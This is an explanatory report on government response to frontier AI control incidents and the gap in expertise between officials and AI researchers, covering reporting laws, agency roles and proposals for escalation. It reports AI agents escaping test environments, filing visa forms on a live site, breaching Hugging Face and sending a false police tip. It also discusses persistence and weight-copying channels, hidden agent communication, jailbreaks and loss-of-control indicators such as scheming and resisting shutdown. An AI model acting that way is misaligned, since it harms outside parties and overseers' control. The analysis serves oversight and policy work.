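# How government security agencies respond to frontier AI incidents, and the expertise gap between officials and AI researchers

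## Which agencies respond to an AI incident and what counts as one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed a series of incidents in the summer of 2026 in which their models escaped test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. In such an incident, government security officials may have only hours to decide whether to step in, and the company that built the model holds most of the facts they need. The officials know about foreign threats and legal powers that the company's researchers have rarely had reason to study.

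### What counts as an incident

Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in the first half of 2026, shows why security officials care about frontier models in particular. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent convened the heads of the largest US banks, and he called the model's capabilities a "step function change". This account comes from *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices.

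An AI agent is a model connected to software tools that let it browse websites, run code or send messages without a person approving each step. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST (the federal standards institute), NSA (the signals-intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cyber-defence agency), defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so breaches limits its operator set. The limits can be implicit, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance uses the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

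*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident in which Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Hoefer thinks this incident was "significant", but that is a matter of judgment because the three agencies have left severity scores to future work and ask each company to set its own criteria in the meantime.

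A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but plainly could have. If an engineer had noticed that the test machine could reach the live site and had cut the connection before the model tried to use it, that would have been a near-miss.

In cases of misuse, a person intends the harm. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to refuse, for instance by presenting a request for working attack code as a scene in a novel. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests, while a narrow one works only in particular circumstances. Misuse differs from a control incident in who gave the instruction. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an AI agent obeys them (a prompt injection), NIST, NSA and CISA treat the resulting actions as instructed.

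The worst case is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. For example, a model might copy itself to computers its developer cannot reach and keep running there. The visa case falls well short of that. Anthropic told the White House that the activity had stopped, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Still, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) noted that researchers had already found warning signs in advanced models, including deception and autonomous replication, and that governments had no common framework for analysing them.

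Officials seldom know at the start what kind of event they face. A perceived incident is an event they treat as a possible AI emergency before anyone has established what happened. It may turn out to be a control incident, a jailbreak, an ordinary hack or nothing serious.

### Why a control incident is not a cyber incident

US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or that violates the rules protecting them. The system or its data is the target of such an incident, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source, and there may be no hacking. For example, an agent causes a control incident if it makes a payment without authority or moves machinery it should have left alone.

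One event can be both a cyber incident and a control incident. In 2026 OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This was a cyber incident for Hugging Face, and it looks like a control incident for OpenAI under the October definition.

The distinction between a hack and a control incident changes what a responder does first. After a hack, investigators go to the victim's machines and look for an intruder. After a control incident, there may be no intruder, the best record of events is in the developer's logs, and other copies of the model may still be active elsewhere. Neither the developer nor the government can always establish alone that the model acted without instructions. The developer's logs can show that no employee or user gave the order, but ruling out an order planted by a foreign intelligence service may require information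 that only NSA or the FBI holds.

NIST divided incidents differently in a set of slides on AI incident response. The slides proposed one category for attacks on AI, where the AI is the object, and another for misuse or malfunction, where the AI is the subject. The second category includes both a person who uses a jailbreak and an agent that misbehaves on its own. The October definition separates these two cases, which makes the diagnosis clearer, though an official may not be able to tell them apart in the first hour.

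### The agencies

The table lists the standing duties of the main US bodies, mostly as Horizon described them in June 2026, soon after President Trump signed an executive order on AI security and a companion national security memorandum, NSPM-11.

| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
| White House and National Security Council | The White House coordinates the agencies. The Council is the president's in-house body for national security policy, although the executive order gave it no task. |
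| National Cyber Director | Runs a small White House office for cyber policy, which reportedly led much of the drafting of the order. |
| Commerce Department | Runs export controls. Its standards institute, NIST, houses the centre that tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers: CAISI in June, CAISSI by October. |
| NSA | Gathers signals intelligence and protects classified systems. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the order. |
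| CISA | Defends civilian federal networks, coordinates security advice for critical infrastructure such as power and water, and receives cyber incident reports. |
| FBI | Leads federal investigations of cyber intrusions and enforces computer-crime law. |

This division of labour has kept changing. Treasury had little to do with AI policy before Mythos, but the order then gave it a leading role in finding and fixing software flaws. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose members include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Defence undersecretary Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, will build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence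 Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

CISA, the agency with the most practice at taking incident reports from companies, does not appear to be part of the task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found it still absent in November and cited experts who thought the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without it. Yet CISA co-wrote the October guidance, which came out the day after the task force's first formal meeting and gives companies channels for reporting incidents to NIST, NSA and CISA. Companies therefore have more than one place to report an incident, and different people receive the report depending on which one they use.

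CAISSI's position is also unsettled. It is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but a White House office recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This could speed up technical advice in an emergency, but it could also make it harder for the testers to tell the White House something unwelcome.

CAISI's main foreign counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that also tests frontier models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has joined NSA, CISA and agencies from Canada and New Zealand in issuing advice on using AI agents safely.

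### Who holds the facts at each stage

The October guidance divides a company's work into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting, in that order. Officials cannot act until someone notifies them, so the government's order is detection, notification, verification, decision and recovery.

Developers are almost entirely responsible for detecting incidents. Somani and colleagues found that detection depends on tests before release and on the developer's own monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told Congress in October 2026 that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. Developers can also be slow to detect incidents. In July 2026, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia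 police, and Anthropic did not detect it until late September. Until then, the company had not told the police that a model wrote the tip.

Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report. When notified, an official typically has a short account from the company, which has the most to lose from a fuller one. The Philadelphia police heard about the incident in early October and objected to the delay. The State Department learned of the visa applications on 8 October, about five months after the first of them. Aydogan writes that on 9 October the Super Intelligence Force declared disclosure a national security obligation but named no penalty for companies that fail to comply.

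To verify that account, officials need facts held by several organisations. The company has the logs, the model and the people who ran the test. The affected organisation knows what reached its own systems; the State Department, for example, could confirm for itself that the visa forms had not damaged its systems. CAISSI and NSA can test the model if they have access to it, and the intelligence agencies can look for foreign involvement. The October guidance asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, which they cannot create after an incident, and to reconstruct what their agents did so that others can check the account later.

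The company and the government then each decide how to respond. The company can stop a test or shut a model down, and the guidance urges its executives to make that choice themselves after hearing the risks. The government can warn other potential victims, open an investigation or use a legal power, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department applied to a particular frontier model in June 2026. Officials know those powers and what else is going on in the world that day, but Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response.

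During recovery, the company again has most of the knowledge. It must find the cause and show that its containment holds before it lets agents run again. Outsiders learn what went wrong only if the company writes it down and shares it. Hoefer points out that the company might hesitate because a candid record of what failed, and of when engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to the next safety team. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by the AI governance think tank GovAI, the breach of Hugging Face led to investigations, but they were voluntary and limited, and they left important questions open.

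### What each side does not know

Officials seldom know how models behave, and experience with ordinary software can mislead them. A software fault usually recurs when someone repeats the steps that caused it. AI agents are nondeterministic, so the same instructions can lead to different actions on the next run. Models may also act differently in a test environment than in normal use. If government testers fail to reproduce an incident, that is weak evidence that the danger has passed, but an official who does not know this could easily conclude that it has.

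Researchers' terms can also be ambiguous. A researcher who says a model "escaped its sandbox" (its sealed-off test environment) may mean that it ended up on a live web form, as in the visa case, or that it broke into another company's servers. These two incidents call for very different responses.

AI researchers also lack knowledge that officials have. Most have no security clearance, so they cannot judge whether an odd pattern in their logs matches something a foreign service is doing. Even the benchmark that helps NSA decide which models count as "covered" is classified. Researchers also don't usually know which legal powers an official could use immediately, or who would have to agree. An organisation chart is of limited help, because Horizon describes power in the White House as somewhat informal and quick to shift. A researcher who assumed in June 2026 that the National Security Council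 was running AI policy, as it had for earlier technologies, would probably have called the wrong office.

Few people understand both security work and AI research, and agencies don't have enough of them. NSPM-11 directs the FBI, the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to maintain "deep, proactive" partnerships with the AI industry, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. These partnerships give officials someone to call, but they don't by themselves enable officials to judge the answers they get.

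### The evidence, and why real cases are few

Laws and official guidance set out what companies and agencies should do in an incident, and a few real cases, mostly from 2026, show what they did. The other evidence is less direct. It includes figures on agencies' staff and their access to models, and experiments on how people understand statements of probability, which are relevant to whether decision-makers understand technical warnings as intended. For AI emergencies that have not happened yet, the evidence comes from crisis exercises and from accidents in older fields such as nuclear power.

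There are few known cases, partly because agents able to cause them are new. But far more incidents have occurred than the public record shows. Johnson reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer of 2026. If so, monitoring missed nearly all of them. Other incidents don't have to be reported. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not reach the state's threshold for a mandatory report. According to GovAI, the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, the firms their agents breached and government evaluators. The known cases are therefore a skewed sample that overrepresents incidents a company chose to publish or an outsider happened to catch.

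## What laws and official guidance require during an incident

During an incident, AI companies can choose whether to comply with most of what the US federal government asks of them. California and the European Union legally require companies to report incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, but most of these requirements apply only once someone has been hurt or a very large danger has appeared. An agent that files unwanted forms on a government website, as in the visa case, may not trigger any of them.

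### The ten key practices of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their ten practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They add that the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
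| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and secure the monitors themselves. |
| Respond | 5. Gather evidence, preserve it and study it. 6. Limit the harm and stop the agent's unwanted actions. |
| Recover | 7. Check that containment holds, and improve it, before agents run again. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. |

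To prepare, a company should give an agent only the access its task needs and tell it plainly what is off limits. Where possible, it should run the agent on single-use machines. If the agent needs network access, the company should restrict it to a list of approved addresses and route the traffic through a monitored gateway. A list containing only the practice copy of the visa form would probably have prevented the 20 applications, because the agent could not have opened the live website.

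The agencies also tell companies to build their defences on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Many security teams apply a less strict standard to internal test machines. A team might leave a small fault unrepaired for a month because outsiders are unlikely to find it, but an agent working inside the machine for hours may well find it.

Companies are also advised to map and restrict persistence mechanisms, which let an agent, or something it has left behind, outlast the session it was running in. This applies especially to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or run a model unmonitored. Johnson notes that agents could also use hidden channels to leave notes for one another and collaborate in secret. For an official, among the most important facts about an incident is whether the agent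 had a channel for copying weights or running a model unmonitored. Stopping the agent probably ends the incident unless such a channel was open, in which case a copy may still be running.

Second, companies should set their own criteria for what counts as an incident and how severe it is, rehearse their response, and give outsiders a way to report problems. Outside reports matter because the victim of an AI agent's actions may notice them before the developer does. For example, a website owner who sees strange traffic needs a contact address that someone at the AI company checks.

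Companies should also work with independent auditors. According to Johnson, critics complain that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too much on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't use established cybersecurity firms. An incident-response firm knows how to preserve evidence and deal with a victim, while METR's staff know much more about why a model might have acted as it did, so a company that hires only one kind of auditor will have a gap in its investigation.

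The agencies warn companies not to rely solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they are testing. They advise having both people and AI systems test the controls beforehand. However, a company should use AI systems for this red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system) only where an agent that strayed from its task could not harm critical systems.

The agencies' descriptions of a control incident do not quite match. The guidance covers significant uninstructed actions whether or not they affect anyone outside the company. In its press release of 20 October, NSA described control incidents as actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. If an agent in a sealed test switched off its own monitoring and affected nothing else, that would be a control incident under the guidance, but a company that read only the press release could reasonably decide that it was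 not. NSA also addressed a wider audience, urging every organisation that uses the technology to adopt the practices and singling out those who defend national security systems and the defence industry's networks.

### Evidence, shutdown and notice to government

The guidance advises companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and to use disposable machines, and the two pieces of advice have to be read together. Wiping a test machine after each run keeps the test environment cleaner, but it also erases the record of what the agent did there. Unless the company has already sent the logs somewhere the agent cannot reach, it will have very little to show an investigator.

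Shutting down a machine can also destroy evidence, because anything held only in its memory is lost. For an agent, that can include the plan it was following. Disconnecting the machine from the network and then copying its state will often stop harm to outsiders while preserving the evidence. But this takes longer, and it is a poor choice if the agent can still do damage without the connection. Engineers can make this choice well only if they have thought about it beforehand.

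For this reason, the agencies place much of the shutdown work in the preparation stage. They ask a company to write a control policy that sets out its responses to defined scenarios, and to build software that enforces the policy automatically. The company should also have mechanisms to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly after detecting an incident or near-miss. Johnson calls the result a "shut down" policy, which governs when the company should take a model or test offline.

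The guidance recommends that executives decide on pauses and restarts themselves. Automatic enforcement is compatible with this if the software stops the individual agent within seconds and executives decide over the following hours whether to stop the whole project. Trouble is more likely at the restart, when the project is falling behind schedule and the people who best understand the fault may also be the ones who want to resume. A cautious executive can cite the seventh practice, which is to verify containment before restarting.

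None of this gives the government power to stop anything. The guidance is addressed to companies, and an official who thought a company was too slow to shut down a model would need other legal authority to intervene.

The reporting stage has three practices because affected parties, the government and the public need different things. A company needs technical details immediately if an agent has gained access to its servers, so that it can fix the vulnerability. Government officials need to know whether the danger is continuing and whether others are exposed. The public can usually wait for a fuller account, and publishing too early could reveal an unfixed vulnerability to attackers.

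Which agency a company notifies first also affects the help it gets. CISA's staff are used to helping victims of hacks, while NIST's testing centre, CAISSI, is better placed to ask about the model. A company that is unsure which it needs would do well to tell both. The agencies' guidance is voluntary, so a company breaks no rule by departing from it, whether by reporting late or by leaving out the most awkward fact. In October the Super Intelligence Force declared disclosure a national security obligation, but this changed little because the declaration carried no penalty.

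### Binding duties in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
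- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, where "catastrophic" means contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

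An escape from a test environment would most likely become reportable under the deception clause, because only that clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm. But the clause requires both deception and a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the company that has to report is the first to judge whether its own model meets both conditions. An agent that broke into another firm's servers without hiding anything from its developer might not qualify, which helps explain how the Hugging Face breach could fall below the state's threshold.

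California requires the report to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The company can add more later in an amended report. If a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue fails to report, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely, and it now defines an incident in much the same way. It also creates an office to receive the reports inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

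The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this class. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act does not set a deadline in days, but a code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines that depend on the harm.

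| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
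| EU, AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for an initial report under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

Under the EU code, a company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. The five-day category explicitly includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights, so it comes closer than either state law to describing the incidents of 2026. Reports under the code should also contain much more information than California requires, including the chain of events, the model's part in it, the company's planned response and a root cause analysis. The company must update an unresolved case at least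 every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The European duty also has a weakness, because it applies to providers that place models on the EU market, while many of the known escapes happened during tests, sometimes with models the company had not released. A company could argue that an incident with an unreleased research model falls outside the Act. The October key practices do not have this gap because the agencies wrote them for training and testing.

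When a reporting deadline starts running can matter as much as how long it is. California's runs from when the incident is discovered, and New York's from when the company determines that one has occurred. In New York, a developer could notice strange activity, spend ten days working out whether its model was responsible, and still report on time. The delay may be legitimate, since it can take a long time to work out what an agent did. But officials hoping to act within hours cannot rely on either state's deadline, or on the EU's shortest one.

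None of these laws requires companies to send the first report to a federal security agency. California's office may pass reports on to the federal government but is not required to. In practice, NSA or CISA will hear of most incidents early only if the company chooses to tell them.

### Executive Order 14409 and its memorandum

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the main presidential document on frontier models, deals with the period before a model's release. It sets up a voluntary review in which developers can let the government assess their most capable models. The assessment is classified, so a developer without the right clearances may find out that its model is covered but not exactly why.

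The order could still help in an incident. If government testers have already examined a model, they know roughly what it can do and can compare the company's account with what they saw. They won't have that knowledge if the developer declined the review or the model was not yet ready for it. The second case is a serious concern because agents can break out during training and testing, well before a company has a finished product to submit.

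A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but generally needs a statute to impose a duty on a private company. This is one reason the review is voluntary. It also explains why, in June 2026, the Commerce Department could restrict a particular model through export controls, which rest on a separate statute, even though the order gave it no power to do so.

The order divides the work among the NSA, the Treasury and others, with no single agency in the lead. Since October, the Super Intelligence Force has ranked above them. A company with a fast-moving incident could reasonably contact any of them first.

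The companion memorandum, NSPM-11, instructs the national security agencies to build partnerships with AI companies, but it does not require the companies to take part. These partnerships may still help in the first hours of an incident, when a company's head of security and an FBI official who already know each other can skip much of the explanation.

### The national cyber incident plan and the CIRCIA rule

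The United States has had a plan for serious cyber incidents since 2016. In a draft update, CISA (2024) described four lines of effort. Asset response means helping the victim protect and restore its systems, threat response means investigating whoever is behind the attack, and intelligence support means giving both groups of responders a picture of the wider threat. The fourth is the affected entity's own response. Under existing arrangements, CISA leads asset response, the FBI and the Justice Department lead threat response, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.

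If an AI agent breaks into a hospital network, this arrangement works reasonably well for the hospital but less well for the developer. The plan has clear roles for victims and attackers, but the developer fits neither, because it is the unwilling source of the attack and also the organisation best able to stop it. Investigators would need to treat the developer as a partner while keeping open the possibility that it had broken the law. If an agent makes unauthorised payments without compromising any computer, it is doubtful that the plan applies at all.

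Federal officials have recognised the need to adapt these arrangements. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from NIST and CAISI, cites the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for the government to build AI incident response into existing doctrine for the public and private sectors. The plan gave NIST, including CAISI, the job of working with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards and response frameworks. The October key practices follow this approach, repeatedly citing NIST's general cybersecurity framework.

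The reporting requirements of the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), the plan's mandatory counterpart, are not yet in force. Congress passed the act in 2022, after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks had shown how little the government learned from voluntary reports. Companies in critical sectors will have to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). These duties begin only when CISA finishes the implementing rule. The agency missed its statutory deadline and then aimed for September 2026, but on 10 November the rule was still awaiting White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

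The statute sets the two deadlines, so CISA cannot change them, but it must decide who has to meet them. The legal blog Byte Back listed the scope of covered entities among the topics for CISA's public meetings in spring 2026. AI development is not one of the government's critical infrastructure sectors, but a large AI company might still come under the rule as part of the information technology sector, depending on how CISA defines covered entities.

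Even a covered AI company would often have nothing to report under CIRCIA, because the duty falls on the organisation that *experiences* the incident. If a developer's agent enters a power company's systems, the power company must report it, but the developer probably doesn't have to, since its own systems may be working properly. The power company's report could be accurate and still omit the most important fact, that the intruder was an AI agent in somebody's test, because the power company has no way of knowing this.

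The CIRCIA duty also excludes near-misses, meaning events that threatened a system without harming it, whereas the October guidance treats them as a source of information about weak controls. The duty would generally exclude unauthorised messages and form submissions too, unless they disrupted the receiving system.

While the rule is pending, CISA has expanded its existing reporting form to include details from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' techniques. These details should help when an AI agent has stolen a password or exploited a software flaw, because it would leave much the same traces as a human intruder. The form is less suited to recording what an AI researcher would ask about: which model was running, what it had been told to do, how many copies there were, and whether anyone has stopped them.

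Unlike voluntary guidance, CIRCIA gives some protection to companies worried that candour will help a plaintiff. It bars lawsuits based solely on the submission of a required report and keeps the report itself out of evidence. This protection applies to incidents that fit the law's definition, but it may not cover an account of a control incident that involved no hacking.

### China's emergency plan and response guide

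In February 2025 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council published a revised national emergency plan that lists AI safety alongside hazards such as earthquakes, epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan sorts emergencies into four levels of severity, and more senior levels of government run the response to more severe emergencies. American guidance has no equivalent for AI and leaves each company to devise its own severity scores.

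In September 2025, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a more detailed guide to emergency response for generative AI services. It has four stages: preparation, monitoring and early warning, emergency handling, and a review to make improvements. This is close to the American sequence, except that the October guidance makes reporting a separate stage. The guide is also formally voluntary, although a Chinese company may find it harder than an American one to ignore advice from a body so close to its regulator.

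TC260 wrote its guide for companies that offer AI services, whose typical emergency is a chatbot producing prohibited content or leaking data, while the American agencies wrote theirs for developers whose agents might escape during training or testing. A Chinese developer with a runaway research agent could use TC260's four stages, but would find less in them about containment than in the American guide.

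China sets binding reporting deadlines in its general rules on cyber incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident, and most other network operators have four. The rules cover harm from software defects and malfunctions as well as from attacks. If an AI agent disabled an important service, the company running it might therefore have to report the incident even if nobody intended the harm. On paper, Chinese officials can require much earlier notice than their counterparts in Washington or Brussels, but a report filed within an hour will often contain little beyond the fact that something is wrong.

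### From a report to a response

A fast report is useful only if the recipient can act on it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop held in May, treats reporting and response as separate activities. Reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority, while information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, meant to help them learn and prevent later incidents. Even if a company does both well, it may still be unclear who will act on the current incident.

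The laws give different powers to the agencies that receive incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives from developers, but SB 53 does not authorise it to halt a model. The European Commission has more power and can request documents, evaluate a model itself and, since August 2026, require a provider to restrict or withdraw one. These procedures are better suited to a dispute lasting weeks than to an emergency that needs a response within hours. Bills in Congress that would give federal officials clearer powers are not yet law.

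Plans also leave many decisions to the people on duty. CISA's draft of the national cyber plan describes it as a flexible structure rather than a step-by-step manual, because every incident is different. This is reasonable for hacks, which responders have decades of experience handling. They have much less experience with AI agents, and a flexible structure may leave an inexperienced official with few clues about what to ask. CISA has begun to define its needs more precisely in at least one respect. Internal guidance from November 2026 sets out for staff what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's own ability to respond, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*.

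Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie cyber reporting requirements to the public purposes they serve. This approach is also useful for AI. If the purpose is to warn other potential victims, a three-line message within an hour is better than a thorough report after two weeks. The thorough report is worth waiting for when the purpose is to find out why safeguards failed, and it should include near-misses. SB 53's 15-day deadline is too slow for warning others, although its 24-hour notice for imminent danger does serve as a warning. The short description it requires has too little detail to explain why safeguards failed.

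We cannot tell from the texts whether companies carry out these duties. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymised, aggregate summary of critical safety incidents each year. This will give outsiders a first official count under the state's law, but a low number could mean that few serious incidents occurred, that companies read the definition narrowly, or that they failed to notice what their models had done.

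## What officials need to know in the first hours

An official reading a report that contained only what California requires would learn that something had happened, but would get little help in deciding what to do. The official may have to choose between waiting, warning possible victims and trying to stop the model. Since 2025, several researchers have proposed ways to recognise an AI emergency and decide who should hear about it. They have focused less on the advice a decision-maker needs next, though an official could work out most of the questions to ask from their proposals.

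### Claims that a company makes before release

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed that companies write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security, with evidence for each specific claim. For example, a company might claim that its model cannot help a programmer with no security training to find and exploit software flaws, and cite an experiment in which novices did no better with the model than without it.

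An incident is then any event that weakens one of these claims. Ortega compares this with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure or other grave harms. Suppose a company learns that someone will use its model to amplify an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. If nobody on call knows much about cyberattacks or water systems, the staff could spend hours arguing about whether serious harm is plausible. With a written claim, they only have to check whether the event contradicts it. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) describes the aim as avoiding both missed threats and unnecessary alarms.

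The case would also help the official who receives the report, because it records what the company believed about the model and why. If the company claimed that a safety classifier (a separate program that blocks dangerous requests) could not be fooled, and the incident showed that it could, every other claim that relies on the classifier is also in doubt.

Companies would have an incentive to claim as little as possible, because each claim could later require them to report an event. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that a government body review the cases and require some broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But staff could spend as long arguing about "unacceptable" as about "plausibly". Ortega also doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim.

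The proposal covers only publicly released models, so it could miss incidents during testing, as could the EU's reporting duty. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write similar cases for models they use internally. If Anthropic had claimed that its test agents could not reach live government websites, the first visa application would have disproved the claim, without anyone having to judge how serious the application was.

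Under Ortega's proposal, a company must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, using an emergency phone line or a short form. The notice describes the events leading up to the incident, its effects and the company's response. Other dangerous industries have similar deadlines. US nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories must report within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment. Nuclear operators must also keep reporting on whether their protective measures are working. A similar requirement would be useful for AI because a company's first account will often be wrong.

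### The power-grid example

Ortega illustrates the proposal with an invented case. A company discovers that someone has used its model to prepare fraudulent messages tailored to particular employees of the electricity grid, a technique called spear-phishing. The company had conceded in its national security case that the model could help with cyberattacks, but claimed that its safeguards would withstand jailbreaks. The discovery weakens that claim, so the event is an incident.

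Six hours later, the company phones the agency. It describes the attack, passes on what it knows about the attacker's identity and plans, and says it has blocked the internet addresses the attacker was using. The agency warns the grid operator, checks that the attack has not yet happened and gives the attacker's details to law enforcement.

The agency starts investigating the cause 20 days after the report. It obtains the full record of the attacker's conversations with the model and finds that a new jailbreak got past the safety classifier. Investigators vary the input and watch how the model's output probabilities change to work out which parts of the jailbreak mattered. The agency then requires companies to test new models against similar jailbreaks before release, and to cover spear-phishing in their national security cases.

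The agency's actions on the first day took little effort and would have made sense even if the report had been partly wrong. Deciding whether to withdraw the model would have been much harder. At hour six, nobody knew how the attacker had got past the safeguards, so nobody could say whether a different attacker could do the same the next morning from a different address. Officials learned this only from the investigation, three weeks later. An agency that had arranged access to the model beforehand could have started a rough version of the investigation's tests on the first afternoon.

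The example is also an easy one because the company notices the misuse before any harm occurs, reports it promptly and knows who is responsible. Ortega does not address whether a government agency would have the technical staff to investigate.

### Warning signs and escalation

In the power-grid case, a person misuses a model that is working roughly as its developer expected. Signs that people are losing control of the model itself are harder to interpret. In a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures. They also want governments to set up protected channels for employees of AI companies to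 raise concerns. In the first hours of an incident, such a channel could give an official a second source inside the company.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly argues that policymakers have to act without a shared, usable understanding of what "loss of control" means.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, tried to supply one by borrowing a method from intelligence work. During the Cold War, US analysts drew up lists of things an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving troops, and watched for them. An *indicator* is something on the list, and an *indication* is evidence that it is happening. The report, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes seven indicators for AI:

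- scheming, or pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulating people or other AI systems
- deception
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring money, access or computing power without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal because training failed to teach the right one
- gradual drift away from safe behaviour

It then sets out warning levels based on where these signs appear and how often.

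| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Repeated incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
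| 5 | Controls have broken down, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

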